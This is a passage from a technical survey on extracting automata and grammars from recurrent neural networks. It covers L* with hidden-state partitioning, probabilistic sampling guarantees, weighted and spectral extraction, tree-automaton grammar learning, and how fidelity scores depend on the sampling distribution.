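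The made-up network from the grid example, with hidden values 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, shows how the splitting works. Suppose L* has already proposed the correct four-state DFA. At first all four values are in one region, which the program pairs with q0. Reading the symbol 0 moves the network to 0.3, which is in the same region, but moves the hypothesis to q1. The suffix 00 separates q0 from q1, since the hypothesis accepts 00 and rejects 000. The network also accepts 00 and rejects 000, so the program splits the region at a point between 0 and 0.3.

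After the restart, 0.3 and 0.6 are still in one region although they belong to q1 and q2, so the program separates them too. It then does the same for 0.6 and 0.9. After three splits, each value has its own region and the search accepts the hypothesis, without anyone having to choose q in advance.

To split a region, Weiss and colleagues use a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups of points with the widest possible margin. They train it to separate the vector that caused the conflict from the vectors that reached the region earlier, using a kernel that allows curved boundaries. The SVMs form a decision tree, and the program finds a vector's region by following their decisions to a leaf. Each split adds exactly one region, regardless of the number of hidden values. If the SVM fails to separate all the vectors, later conflicts can lead to further splits.

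The search can end too early because the partition starts so coarse. In the made-up network, the first hypothesis has one state and accepts every string. The network also accepts the empty string, 0 and 1, and the vectors it reaches on these strings are all in the same region. The search would find no new region to explore and would accept this wrong hypothesis without trying any string longer than one symbol.

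Weiss and colleagues therefore give the program one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects, and the program checks both at every equivalence query. In the running example, 000 can serve as the rejected string.

They also make the first split much more aggressive than the later ones. The program picks the d hidden values that differ most between the vector that caused the conflict and the mean of the others, and cuts each one halfway between the two. This produces up to 2^d regions, however many hidden values the network has. In their experiments d was 10, giving at most 1,024 regions. The idea comes from the grid method, but the program cuts only these d dimensions.

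For some networks, the hypothesis and the partition take a long time to agree, and the DFA can grow to more than 30,000 states. Weiss and colleagues therefore set a time or size limit and return the last hypothesis from L* if the program reaches it. They chose this over the automaton based on the partition, which was often less accurate. The program also returns the shortest counterexample available, because long ones often made the hypothesis much larger with little improvement.

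In *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud also combine exact learning with a partition of the hidden-state space, but they draw the boundaries with hyperplanes.

### Real counterexamples, unproven equivalence

Every counterexample in this method is real, because the program has run the network on it and got a different verdict from the hypothesis's. Concrete inputs also justify every state of the extracted automaton. Any two states have different rows in the observation table, so the network accepted one state's string and rejected the other's when the same suffix was added to both. The automaton therefore can't have more states than the minimal DFA for the network's language, if such a DFA exists.

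A tester can therefore learn something from the size of the automaton. If the target language needs ten states and L* finds 100, the network has learned something more complicated than the target. A large automaton from a partitioning method is weaker evidence of this, because a badly drawn partition can add complexity that remains after minimisation, as Weiss and colleagues point out.

A single misclassified string can add many states. Suppose a network classifies every string in the running example correctly except 0001000, which it wrongly accepts. The DFA must recognise this exact string, so each of its eight prefixes, including the empty string and the full string, needs its own state. The DFA still needs the original four states for all other strings, which brings the total to 12. A longer misclassified string could add more. Methods that keep only the most frequent transition can discard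 such exceptions, but L* does not. Keeping them helps a tester looking for rare faults, but the automaton soon becomes too large to read.

An accepted automaton may still differ from the network, because acceptance only means that the search found no conflict with the regions it had. In one experiment, Weiss and colleagues trained three LSTMs with 100 hidden units per layer, each on a different language that needed five states. For one of them, the program accepted a two-state automaton. On random strings of length 10, the three extracted automata agreed with their networks 93% of the time on average. If the two five-state automata agreed completely, the two-state one agreed only about 79% of the time. Weiss and colleagues suggest a finer initial split when random sampling shows that the automaton is too simple.

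An automaton can also have wrong transitions even though every state is justified. L* chooses a transition's destination by matching rows, and a suffix it has not tried yet may separate two prefixes that still look the same. Such errors are especially likely when a time limit stops the process. The final automaton may then separate many states correctly and still often mispredict the network's verdict.

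### Small regular languages

Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer GRU with hidden size 100 on each of the seven Tomita grammars. Their method extracted the correct DFA from each network in under two seconds. The networks' accuracy on a separate development set was 99.94% for the sixth grammar and 100% for the other six.

They then generated random 10-state DFAs over an alphabet of three symbols and trained GRUs with hidden sizes of 50, 100 and 500 on them. With extraction limited to 30 seconds, the extracted automata agreed with their networks on 99.9% of random strings of length 1,000. Eight of the nine automata had 10 or 11 states. The other had 155 but agreed with its network just as often. That network may have misclassified a few rare strings, which would add states without affecting agreement much.

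LSTMs did slightly worse in one case, with a hidden size of 500 and 10-state languages, where the automata agreed with the networks on only about 93% of the strings. Across all 54 networks trained on random languages, including simpler languages and larger alphabets, extraction produced exactly the target language in 36 cases. Some of the other 18 may not be extraction failures, because the network itself may have learned a slightly different language.

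On the same networks, Weiss and colleagues tried the grid method with q = 2, the coarsest setting. It did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states. They could process almost none of the test strings of length 1,000, because the strings soon led to transitions the search had not explored. On the strings they could process, accuracy was often above 99%, but this may be weak evidence that the partition was good, because with 2^50 or more cells, every vector could have its own cell, and the automaton would only record what the network had done.

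L* has a practical advantage over grid search because each of its hypotheses is a complete DFA. If time runs out, the user still has an automaton that can classify any string, whereas an unfinished grid search has missing transitions.

### Balanced parentheses

Balanced parentheses are a harder case because no DFA can recognise them at every nesting depth. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on strings of parentheses and the letters a to z, nested up to 11 levels deep. Both networks classified all of their roughly 44,700 training strings correctly. The experiment compared the guided search with an equivalence check that tried up to 1,000 random strings of each length, starting with the shortest. Each extraction had a time limit of 400 seconds.

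| Network | Equivalence check | Greatest depth handled correctly | Agreement with the network on its training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | guided search | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | random strings | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | guided search | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | random strings | 3 | 94.19% |

L* produced a series of DFAs that each handled balanced parentheses up to some depth, and a counterexample then led to a DFA that handled one more level. The guided search found short counterexamples such as `((()))`, each in less than 11 seconds for the GRU. The random check took 32.6 seconds to find its second counterexample for the GRU and then found no more. With 28 symbols, the chance that a random six-symbol string is `((()))` is about 1 in 482 million. Longer strings offer more ways to reach the same depth, but most random strings are still unbalanced.

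The guided search also found a fault in the GRU, which had made no mistakes on its training set. The ninth counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network accepted. The random check found no such string. The automata extracted with k-means, using up to 100 clusters, came close to the right behaviour only up to depth 3 and also accepted some unbalanced strings.

### Networks with perfect test scores

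Three networks, including the email network described earlier, scored 100% on their training sets and their test sets of 2,000 strings without having learned the target language. Each extraction ran until its 400-second limit.

| Target language | Size of training set | States in the last automaton | Agreement with the network on the training set | A string the network wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
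| Simple email addresses | 40,000 | 134 | near chance | `25.net` |
| Letters mixed with the digits 1 to 5 in order | 20,000 | 118 | 100% | `aca11` |
| Lists without nesting in the JSON data format | 20,000 | 441 | 100% | `[S,,` |

The email network shows that the method can find errors long before it produces a usable automaton. The search found `25.net` within five seconds and `2hs.net` later, neither of which has an @ sign. L* proposed the 134-state automaton after 178 seconds and did not complete another hypothesis before the 400-second limit. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could represent what the network had learned. In the same time, random sampling found no counterexample apart from the one they had supplied, and k-means returned an automaton that rejects everything.

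In the digits language, letters may appear anywhere, but the digits must include at least one 1, followed by at least one 2, and so on up to 5. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed a seven-state DFA that recognizes exactly this language. If the program had stopped there, a tester would have concluded that the network was correct. But the search went on for another 85 seconds and found that the network accepts `aca11`, whose only digits are 1s. The next counterexample, `blw11`, revealed the same kind of error.

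Six states are enough for the target language of JSON lists, but the extracted automaton had 441. It agreed with the network on every random string in the comparison. Almost all random strings over these symbols are malformed lists, so this agreement is weaker evidence of a match than the agreement on the training set, where half the strings were valid.

In the journal version, Weiss and colleagues likewise interpret some large automata for simple target languages as signs that the network failed to generalise. These examples also show that a perfect test score can prove little. Weiss and colleagues compare them with Gorman and Sproat's LSTM-based system for number normalisation, which was trained on 22 million examples. It made no errors on a development set of 2.2 million examples, but made a few on another 240,000.

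### Random strings with a guarantee

Random strings did poorly in these experiments, but unlike the guided search, they can put a bound on how often the automaton and the network disagree. Angluin explained how to replace equivalence queries with random samples, and *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (Mayr and Yovine, 2018) applied this approach to neural networks. The resulting automaton is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that it is likely to disagree with the network on only a small fraction of strings drawn from the sampling distribution.

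The user chooses a distribution D from which to draw the strings, an acceptable error rate e, and an acceptable risk d that the guarantee fails. For the i-th equivalence query, the program draws

r_i = (1/e) · (ln(1/d) + i · ln 2)

strings, rounded up, and runs both the network and the hypothesis on each one. Any disagreement is a counterexample. If there is none, the program accepts the hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − d, an accepted automaton then disagrees with the network on at most a fraction e of the strings from D.

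The formula limits the chance of accepting a bad hypothesis by luck. If the true rate of disagreement is greater than e, each random string misses the disagreement with probability below 1 − e, so all r_i strings miss it with probability below (1 − e)^r_i. The formula makes r_i large enough to keep this at or below d/2^i. The total risk over all queries is therefore at most d/2 + d/4 + d/8 + ... = d. The sample has to grow because each further query is another chance to accept a bad hypothesis.

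For e = 0.01 and d = 0.05, the program needs the following samples:

| Equivalence query | Random strings |
|---|---|
| 1st | 369 |
| 2nd | 439 |
| 10th | 993 |
| 100th | 7,232 |

Each new query adds about 69 strings to the sample size. This size does not depend on the number of hidden values, and the program needs only the network's classifications. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) uses the same formula in place of a search through an RNN's hidden states, so its method can also be applied to other architectures.

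The guarantee holds only for strings drawn from D, so the choice of D matters as much here as for any fidelity score. If D consists of random strings of the email network's 38 symbols, an automaton that rejects everything would probably pass the check, because valid endings are rare (only about one random string in two million ends in `.net`). Sampling slightly altered email addresses would be more useful, but the guarantee would then apply only to strings altered in that way.

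Even with a suitable distribution, an automaton with an error rate of 1% can miss the rare faults that a tester may be looking for. Lowering e to one in a million increases the first sample from 369 strings to about 3.7 million. The bound also covers only how closely the automaton matches the network, not whether the network is correct.

The process may also never end. Mayr points out that RNNs can, in theory, recognise languages that no DFA can, so every hypothesis may fail. Mayr and Yovine's version, Bounded-L*, therefore limits the number of states and the length of the membership queries, and returns the last hypothesis if it reaches either limit. The original guarantee does not cover this hypothesis, because it failed the last equivalence check.

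Mayr derives a weaker bound from the number of disagreements in that check. If k of the r strings revealed a disagreement, the error rate e in the guarantee has to be replaced by any value above

e* = (1/(r − k)) · (ln C(r, k) + ln(1/d))

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k strings out of r. With 369 strings and d = 0.05, one disagreement raises the limit from 1% to about 2.4%. Five disagreements raise it to about 7.6%, although they make up only 1.4% of the sample.

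In one experiment, Mayr used an LSTM that had learned its task badly and disagreed with the target DFA on about 43% of the test strings. Mayr ran Bounded-L* on it 20 times, with e and d both set to 0.05 and a limit of 10 states. Every run reached the limit, which the program checks only after building a hypothesis, so the final automata had 11 to 13 states. They still disagreed with the network on fewer than 5% of random test strings, so they matched it much better than the target DFA did.

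The 20 runs produced six different automata because the random samples led to different counterexamples. A tester who repeats the extraction on the same network may therefore get different states and transitions to cover.

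## Extracting weighted automata and grammars

Many recurrent networks output probabilities rather than accept or reject decisions. A language model gives a probability for every possible next symbol after each prefix, and for the end of the string. A sentiment classifier gives the probability that a review is positive. A DFA can only record whether such a number is above or below a threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5 it treats a review scored 0.51 the same as one scored 0.99.

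Thresholds work even worse for language models. The probability of a string is the product of its next-symbol probabilities, and the probabilities of all strings add to 1. At most 1,000 strings can therefore have a probability of 0.001 or more, and a DFA that accepts exactly these strings does little more than list them. A DFA that accepts every string with nonzero probability will probably accept everything, because trained networks seldom assign any string a probability of exactly zero.

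### Automata with numbers

A weighted automaton assigns each string a number. Every state has an initial weight and a final weight, and every symbol has a weight for each pair of states. With the initial weights in a row vector α, the final weights in a column vector β, and one matrix M per symbol, the weight of a string is

A(σ1 … σn) = α · M_σ1 · … · M_σn · β

The weights can be any real numbers, including negative ones. In a probabilistic automaton they are probabilities. The initial weights add up to 1, and so do the weights of the transitions leaving each state together with its final weight, which is the probability of stopping there. A deterministic weighted automaton moves from state to state like a DFA. If its weights are also probabilities, it is a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA). Here is one with two states:

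| State | On 0 | On 1 | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | to B, 1/2 | to A, 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B | to B, 1/4 | to A, 1/4 | 1/2 |

On the string 010, the automaton moves from A to B, back to A, and again to B, where it stops. The probability is 1/2 · 1/4 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/32. The matrix formula gives the same result. It starts from α = (1, 0), and the three symbols turn this vector into (0, 1/2), (1/8, 0) and (0, 1/16) in turn. Multiplying the last vector by the final weights (1/4, 1/2) gives 1/32.

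Each of these vectors has only one nonzero entry, because the automaton is deterministic. In a nondeterministic weighted automaton, a prefix can have weight on every state, so a tester can't say which state a test has visited.

### L* with a tolerance

*Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapts L* to extract PDFAs from language models. A membership query returns the probability of a string's last symbol, given the symbols before it. The table starts with one column for each symbol and one for the end of the string, so each row contains the complete next-symbol distribution after its prefix. The probabilities of whole strings would be less useful because they are close to zero for all long strings, which would make the rows for long prefixes look alike.

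L* would rarely find two identical rows, since the network can produce a slightly different distribution after every prefix. Weiss and colleagues therefore treat two rows as equal if no corresponding entries differ by more than a tolerance t, usually 0.1.

This relation is not transitive. Suppose the probability of a 1 is 0.30 after the prefix u, 0.38 after v and 0.46 after w. Then u matches v and v matches w, but u and w differ by 0.16 and don't match, so v could share a state with either of them, but all three can't share one. Rounding the probabilities to fixed intervals would avoid this problem, but it could separate 0.099 from 0.101, much as the grid method separates neighbouring hidden vectors.

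To build the states, the program first groups similar rows. It splits any group whose members lead to different groups on the same symbol, then keeps splitting until any two rows in a group are within t of each other. These later splits can make the transitions disagree again, so the program ends by repeating the transition check. The number of states depends on t and on how the program groups borderline prefixes, so the states are not a fixed list for a tester to cover.

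The program answers equivalence queries by sampling up to 500 strings and comparing the automaton's and the network's distributions after every prefix. If it has to stop early, the automaton is still within t of the network on every prefix in the table.

In most of the experiments, the program also ignored new prefixes whose last symbol had a probability below 0.01. A network tends to give an impossible symbol a tiny probability instead of zero, and following such symbols can add many useless states. Ignoring these prefixes helps keep the automaton small but risks losing rare behaviour.

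Weiss and colleagues tested the method on two-layer LSTMs. For each of seven networks trained on probabilistic versions of the Tomita grammars, it recovered the structure of the original automaton in about a minute. It did the same for three languages in which the next symbol can depend on symbols arbitrarily far back, with automata of nine, five and four states. On these three, the extracted automaton always gave the same most likely next symbol as the network.

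### Spectral extraction from a Hankel matrix

Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, query the network on a fixed set of strings and use linear algebra to compute a weighted automaton from its outputs. Their method needs neither a tolerance nor counterexamples.

The answers go into a Hankel matrix, which has a row for each prefix, a column for each suffix, and the probability of the combined string in each cell. The complete matrix is infinite, but a small block can be enough. For the two-state example, a sufficient block is:

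| Prefix | Suffix: empty | Suffix: 0 |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/16 |

A function's Hankel matrix resembles the observation table of L*, but rows no longer have to be equal to share states. The rank of the matrix is the largest number of rows of which none is a linear combination of the others. A weighted automaton can compute the function exactly if and only if this rank is finite, and the smallest such automaton has as many states as the rank.

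*Learning Weighted Automata over Principal Ideal Domains* (2019) gives the example of a function that assigns the number 2^j − 1 to a string of j a's. With the suffixes "empty" and a, the rows for zero, one, two and three a's are (0, 1), (1, 3), (3, 7) and (7, 15). No two rows are the same, so a method that needs equal rows would keep adding states. But the third row is three times the second minus twice the first, and the same rule gives every later row from the two before it, so two states are enough for a weighted automaton.

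To find the states, the program writes the matrix H as a product of two smaller matrices, P and S. Each row of P shows how a prefix distributes its weight over the states, and each row of S shows the weight of every suffix when read from one state. One factorisation for the example is:

```
      H                P              S
| 1/4  1/4  |     | 1   0  |     | 1/4  1/4 |
| 1/4  1/16 |  =  | 0  1/2 |  ·  | 1/2  1/8 |
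```

The program also needs a matrix H_σ for each symbol σ, in which each cell contains the probability of the prefix, then σ, then the suffix. With P⁺ and S⁺ as the pseudoinverses of P and S (ordinary inverses in this example), the transition weights are

M_σ = P⁺ · H_σ · S⁺

The initial weights are the row of H for the empty prefix multiplied by S⁺, and the final weights are P⁺ multiplied by the column for the empty suffix. This recovers the original two-state automaton.

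Other factorisations also work, such as taking P as the identity matrix and S as H itself. The resulting automaton assigns every string the same probability as before, but the weights leaving its first state, together with the final weight, add up to 1.5, so they are not probabilities. A spectral automaton can therefore match the network's output perfectly even though its individual states and transitions mean very little to a tester.

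For a real network, the program uses singular value decomposition to split the matrix into components and keeps the r largest. The user chooses r, which is also the number of states. Dropping the smaller components can give some strings a negative weight, which Ayache and colleagues treat as a probability of zero.

They trained GRUs on 48 synthetic problems from PAutomaC, a competition on learning probabilistic automata, and on two real datasets, one of English verbs spelled letter by letter and one of fuel-consumption readings from trucks. They compared the automata with the networks using perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the test strings more probability. On all but two of the synthetic problems, the best automaton's perplexity was close to the network's. They also compared each model's five most likely next symbols, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and about 70% of the automata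 scored above 0.8.

The two measures can give different results. On problem 21, the perplexities were within 5% of each other, but the automaton gave 37% of the test strings a negative weight, and the best score for next symbols was only 0.54. A good result on whole strings is thus weak evidence that the automaton matches the network at each step.

Weiss and colleagues compared spectral extraction with their own method and with n-grams, which predict the next symbol from counts of what followed the previous n − 1 symbols. The error rates below measure how often each model's most likely next symbol differed from the network's. SPiCe was another competition, in which the task was to predict the next symbol.

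| Training data of the network | L* with tolerance | Spectral | n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-state automaton | 0% | 0% | 12.9% |
| SPiCe 2 (synthetic) | 8.0% | 26.3% | 27.8% |
| SPiCe 4 (English verbs) | 30.1% | 45.3% | 9.9% |
| SPiCe 9 | 50.3% | 30.3% | 12.3% |

The n-grams had the lowest error on six of the ten SPiCe networks, but they needed five million samples and up to 187,000 table entries. They are poorly suited to testing because, although an n-gram is a PDFA, its states are just the possible sequences of recent symbols, which would be the same for any network with that alphabet.

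The tolerance t can matter a lot. On SPiCe 1, with t = 0.1, the program accepted a single-state automaton with a 37.6% error rate. With t = 0.05 and no minimum probabilities, it found 152 states and the error rate fell to 9.3%.

### Regression on hidden states

Random samples can miss rare disagreements, so Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, adapted the guided search for counterexamples to weighted automata. The original search assigns each hidden vector to one state of a DFA. A weighted automaton may instead have weight on several states at once, recorded in a row vector that they call its configuration. They therefore used regression to learn a function that predicts the automaton's configuration from the network's hidden vector after the same prefix.

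The search extends strings one symbol at a time and gives priority to those whose predicted configurations are far from the ones it has examined. A string is a counterexample if the two outputs differ by at least 0.05. The search stops extending a string when more than M examined strings have nearly the same predicted configuration. It accepts the automaton if no strings are left, or if the next one is longer than 20 symbols.

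They generated random weighted automata with 10 to 20 states and trained LSTMs to reproduce their outputs, which ranged from 0 to 1. With M = 5, the extracted automata had a mean squared error of 0.00044 against the networks, or a typical error of about 0.02. A plain breadth-first search that looked up to 5,000 strings past the previous counterexample did slightly better in about the same time, nearly two hours on average.

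The guided search had an advantage when the training strings left out certain patterns, such as a symbol that returns after a different one. In those cases, the most restrictive setting, M = 2, gave the most accurate automata on strings like those in the training set. Okudono and colleagues suspect that the network behaves unpredictably on the missing patterns, and that counterexamples from them only disturb the extraction, though a tester may want to see those counterexamples.

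### Learning from traces of clusters

L* has to try every symbol of the alphabet, which is impractical when the symbols are words. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by giving the automaton a much smaller alphabet. The method runs a classifier network on its training set, groups the hidden vectors with k-means, and replaces each text with the sequence of clusters it passes through, followed by its label. With two clusters, a nine-word film review became the trace 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, P, where P stands for positive.

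The learning algorithm AAlergia arranges the traces in a prefix tree and counts how often each branch occurs. It merges two nodes if they end in the same symbol and have similar probabilities for everything that can follow. The merged tree is a probabilistic automaton over clusters. For the example review, the automaton gave the trace a 0.85 probability of ending in the positive label.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 20 LSTMs and GRUs, trained on the Tomita grammars, balanced parentheses and two sets of film reviews. On short IMDB reviews, the automata agreed with the networks on about 96% of the test set. An earlier method, which kept only the most frequent transition between clusters, reached 62%. L* with the guided search was about 3 percentage points better on the artificial languages, but it timed out on both sets of reviews.

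One LSTM learned the sixth Tomita grammar badly, classifying only 64% of the test strings correctly. The automaton extracted from it classified 62% correctly but agreed with the LSTM on 86%, so it reproduced many of the LSTM's mistakes.

These fidelity scores are hard to compare with those of L*, because the automaton reads clusters of the network's hidden vectors instead of the text. A user has to run the network on each new review to get these clusters, so the automaton can't predict how the network will classify a review the network hasn't processed. The network also computes its label from the last hidden vector, so some of the agreement probably comes from the clusters and not from the automaton's transitions.

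The automaton for the IMDB network grew from five states with two clusters to 1,505 with ten, but its fidelity sometimes fell as the number of clusters rose.

### Grammars for nested structure

Adding weights to an automaton does not remove the limit on nesting. On a weighted version of balanced parentheses, the automata extracted by Okudono and colleagues worked only to a depth of one or two. A context-free grammar, which is a set of rules for replacing symbols, has no such limit. Two rules are enough to generate balanced parentheses: S can become `(S)S`, or S can become nothing.

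In a conference tutorial, Weiss (2021) listed two ways to extract grammars from recurrent networks. *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yellin and Weiss, 2021) starts from the series of DFAs that L* generates. Later DFAs in the series often handle deeper nesting. The algorithm looks for the pattern by which each DFA extends earlier ones and converts that pattern into grammar rules.

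The grammar then continues the pattern to any depth, but the network may not. Yellin and Weiss note that a network becomes less accurate as nesting deepens and matching brackets move further apart, and they suggest using the grammar to help the network classify correct strings. Such a grammar would hide the network's failures on deep nesting from a tester.

*Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning* (Barbot, Bollig and colleagues, 2021) turns strings into trees. The method requires a fixed division of the alphabet into opening brackets, closing brackets and other symbols. Each opening bracket becomes a node with two branches. The first contains everything inside the pair, and the second contains the matching closing bracket followed by the rest of the string.

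A tree automaton works upwards from the leaves and gives each node a state based on its symbol and the states of its children. For balanced parentheses, it needs only two states besides a rejecting one:

- An empty leaf gets the state "balanced".
- A closing bracket above a balanced branch gets the state "closed".
- An opening bracket with a balanced first branch and a closed second branch gets the state "balanced".

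The same three rules work at any depth, because deeper nesting only makes the tree taller. Barbot and colleagues learn the automaton with a version of L* for trees and convert it into a grammar. For equivalence queries, they combine random sampling with A*, a search that tries the most promising candidates first. They report "good preliminary results" on networks from earlier work.

Dividing the alphabet restricts which languages the method can learn. Bollig and Khmelnitsky, who co-wrote the paper, gave palindromes as an example of a language it cannot learn in ICGI's comments on the paper (2021). In the palindrome abba, the same letters would have to open in the first half and close in the second.

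da Silva and Yovine found a more serious problem for testing. Some trees do not represent any well-formed string, and the original method answers "reject" for these without running the network. The extracted grammar therefore can't reveal that the network accepts unbalanced strings. In their version, the program runs the network whenever such a tree spells an unbalanced string, and uses the answer to build the tree automaton.

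They tested 18 targets, none of them a recurrent network. Fifteen were languages from the earlier work that fit the method by construction, and in 24,228 attempts the program found no unbalanced string that these targets accepted. Two were artificial targets designed to accept some or all unbalanced strings, and the program found many that they accepted. The last was a transformer trained to recognise balanced parentheses, which reads the whole string at once. They also tried a version that reads from left to right, but left it out of the main results because it rejected every non-empty string in their sample.

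On the remaining transformer, the original treatment of unbalanced strings produced exactly the right two-rule grammar, but the network had learned something quite different. When the program could query it on unbalanced strings, the network accepted 9,535 of 12,001, some with too many opening brackets and some with too many closing ones. These figures do not give the network's error rate on random unbalanced strings, because the learning algorithm chose the queries and different trees can represent the same string. The tree automaton grew from 2 states to 53, but the grammar extracted from it still agreed with the two-rule grammar on all the balanced strings in the comparison.

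## How faithful the extracted automata are

The fidelity of an automaton A to a network R is the probability that both give the same verdict on a string w drawn from a distribution D:

F_D(A, R) = P( A(w) = R(w) )

To estimate how faithful an extracted automaton A is to its recurrent network R, a program runs both on a sample of inputs and calculates the percentage on which they agree. Changing the distribution from which the inputs are sampled can move this percentage from zero to almost 100% while A and R stay the same.

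Balanced parentheses are a good example. Of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 parentheses, only 16,796 are balanced. If a network classifies every string correctly, an automaton that rejects everything agrees with it on 98.4% of them. A better automaton might accept the 4,181 balanced strings nested up to three levels deep and reject everything else.

| Distribution D | Automaton that rejects everything | Automaton that handles three levels |
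|---|---|---|
| All strings of 20 symbols, equally likely | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Training set, half balanced, at most three levels deep | 50% | 100% |
| Half balanced and half unbalanced, 20 symbols | 50% | 62.4% |
| Only balanced strings, 20 symbols | 0% | 24.9% |
| Half balanced and half unbalanced, 40 symbols | 50% | 50.5% |
| All strings of 40 symbols, equally likely | 99.4% | 99.4% |

To see where these numbers come from, let p be the share of strings from D that the network accepts, a the agreement on those strings, and r the agreement on the strings it rejects. Then

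F_D(A, R) = p · a + (1 − p) · r

Only 1.6% of uniformly random strings of 20 parentheses are accepted, so an automaton that gets every accepted string wrong loses just 1.6 percentage points of accuracy.

The three-level automaton cannot track deeper nesting, but it agrees with the network on the entire training set because no string there nests more than three levels deep. The weakness is clearest on longer strings, since only about 1% of balanced strings of 40 symbols stay within three levels.

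The right distribution of strings depends on the purpose. Uniformly random strings are a reasonable choice for testing how a network handles malformed input, but they provide almost no information about how it handles valid input.

### Which networks and grammars

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied one extraction method to simple RNNs, second-order networks, LSTMs, GRUs and MI-RNNs trained on all seven Tomita grammars. An MI-RNN multiplies the contribution of the input by that of the hidden state, which approximates a second-order network. For each grammar, all five types had roughly the same number of weights, and each network trained until it made no errors on its training set.

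Wang and colleagues extracted automata by clustering with k-means, keeping the more frequent transitions, and minimising the result. For each pairing of network type and grammar, they ran ten trials with different random starts and tried every number of clusters from 3 to 15, which gave 130 automata per pairing.

On the easier grammars, including the one in the running example, the automata extracted from every type of network approached 100% accuracy as the number of clusters grew. On the fifth and sixth grammars, only second-order networks and MI-RNNs ever yielded the correct DFA. The fifth grammar requires an even number of zeros and an even number of ones, and the sixth requires the difference between the two counts to be a multiple of three.

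Wang and colleagues relate the difficulty to how close accepted and rejected strings are. They calculated how many symbols have to change, on average, to turn a string from accepted to rejected or the reverse. For strings of 14 symbols, the average is 4 for the first grammar, which allows only ones, and 1.22 for the running example. It is exactly 1 for the fifth and sixth grammars, so a network has to keep track of every symbol.

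High accuracy did not always mean a correct automaton. On the second grammar, which consists of repetitions of the string 10, the automata from simple RNNs were close to 100% accurate, but only around 10% of them were exactly right. Very few strings belong to this grammar, so an automaton can probably score well while getting some of them wrong.

Wang and colleagues compared the automata with the grammar instead of the network, so these scores do not strictly measure fidelity. A failure on the fifth grammar could therefore come from either the network or the clustering. Weiss and colleagues used queries to recover the correct DFA from a GRU for every Tomita grammar, which suggests that clustering was at least part of the problem.

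In an earlier study of second-order networks, the same group found that the random initial value of the hidden vector strongly affected the extracted automaton when there were few clusters, but had a negligible effect when there were enough.

### Superstates

Another way to study extraction is to check whether the hidden vectors encode the target automaton's states, which requires knowing the target. The experimenter runs the network and the minimal DFA on the same inputs, labels each hidden vector with the DFA's current state, and trains a classifier, called a decoder, to predict the label from the vector.

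In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained decoders to map RNN states to the states of a minimal DFA. They tested about 500 regular languages whose minimal DFAs had up to 14 states, generating 1,000 training strings for each language, half of them valid. The decoders were not very accurate, and they got worse as the number of DFA states grew. Nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones, so the shape of the boundaries between states probably didn't cause the errors.

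Michalenko and colleagues then merged the DFA's states two at a time, always choosing the pair whose merger raised the decoder's accuracy the most. A few mergers usually gave high accuracy. They concluded that the networks encode a coarser version of the automaton, in which one "superstate" stands for several original states. In a network trained on simple email addresses, the first mergers joined two states that both read letters from a to d but belong to different parts of the address. In a network for dates, the merged states tended to share a position in the string.

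Merging states always makes decoding easier, and with a single state left the decoder cannot be wrong. Michalenko and colleagues therefore compared their mergers with random ones, which improved decoding less. They also measured transitional accuracy by decoding the current hidden vector to a state, applying the DFA's transition to that state, and checking whether the result was in the superstate decoded from the network's next hidden vector. This accuracy was also high after a few mergers.

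The finding is a problem for testers because, for any two states of a minimal DFA, some continuation is accepted from one and rejected from the other. A network that represented both states with the same vectors would therefore misclassify at least one string. Either the networks made such mistakes, or their vectors differed in a way the decoders missed. Merging the two states during extraction reproduces a real fault in the first case, but hides a distinction that the network makes in the second.

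### Clusters without labels

Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, tested the clustering hypothesis on a larger scale. They trained simple RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs of several sizes on 59 regular languages, including three Tomita grammars, a model of a server for the messaging protocol MQTT, and 54 randomly generated automata with up to 12 states. They kept the 1,350 networks with at least 80% accuracy.

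Given state labels, logistic regression, a linear method, assigned every sampled vector to the right DFA state in 91% of the networks, and linear discriminant analysis did so in 74%. These results look much better than those of Michalenko and colleagues, possibly because each network was trained on 50,000 strings instead of 1,000. Some of the superstates may therefore have come from networks that had not fully learned their languages.

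Someone extracting an unknown automaton has no labels and has to rely on clustering. To measure how well that works, Muškardin and colleagues defined the ambiguity of a cluster as the entropy of the DFA states in it:

amb(k) = − Σ_q (n_qk / n_k) · log_|Q| (n_qk / n_k)

Here n_k is the number of vectors in cluster k, n_qk is how many belong to state q, and |Q| is the number of states in the DFA. Ambiguity is 0 if all the vectors belong to one state and 1 if they are spread evenly over the states. In the running example, where the DFA has four states, a cluster with eight vectors from q0 and two from q1 has an ambiguity of 0.36.

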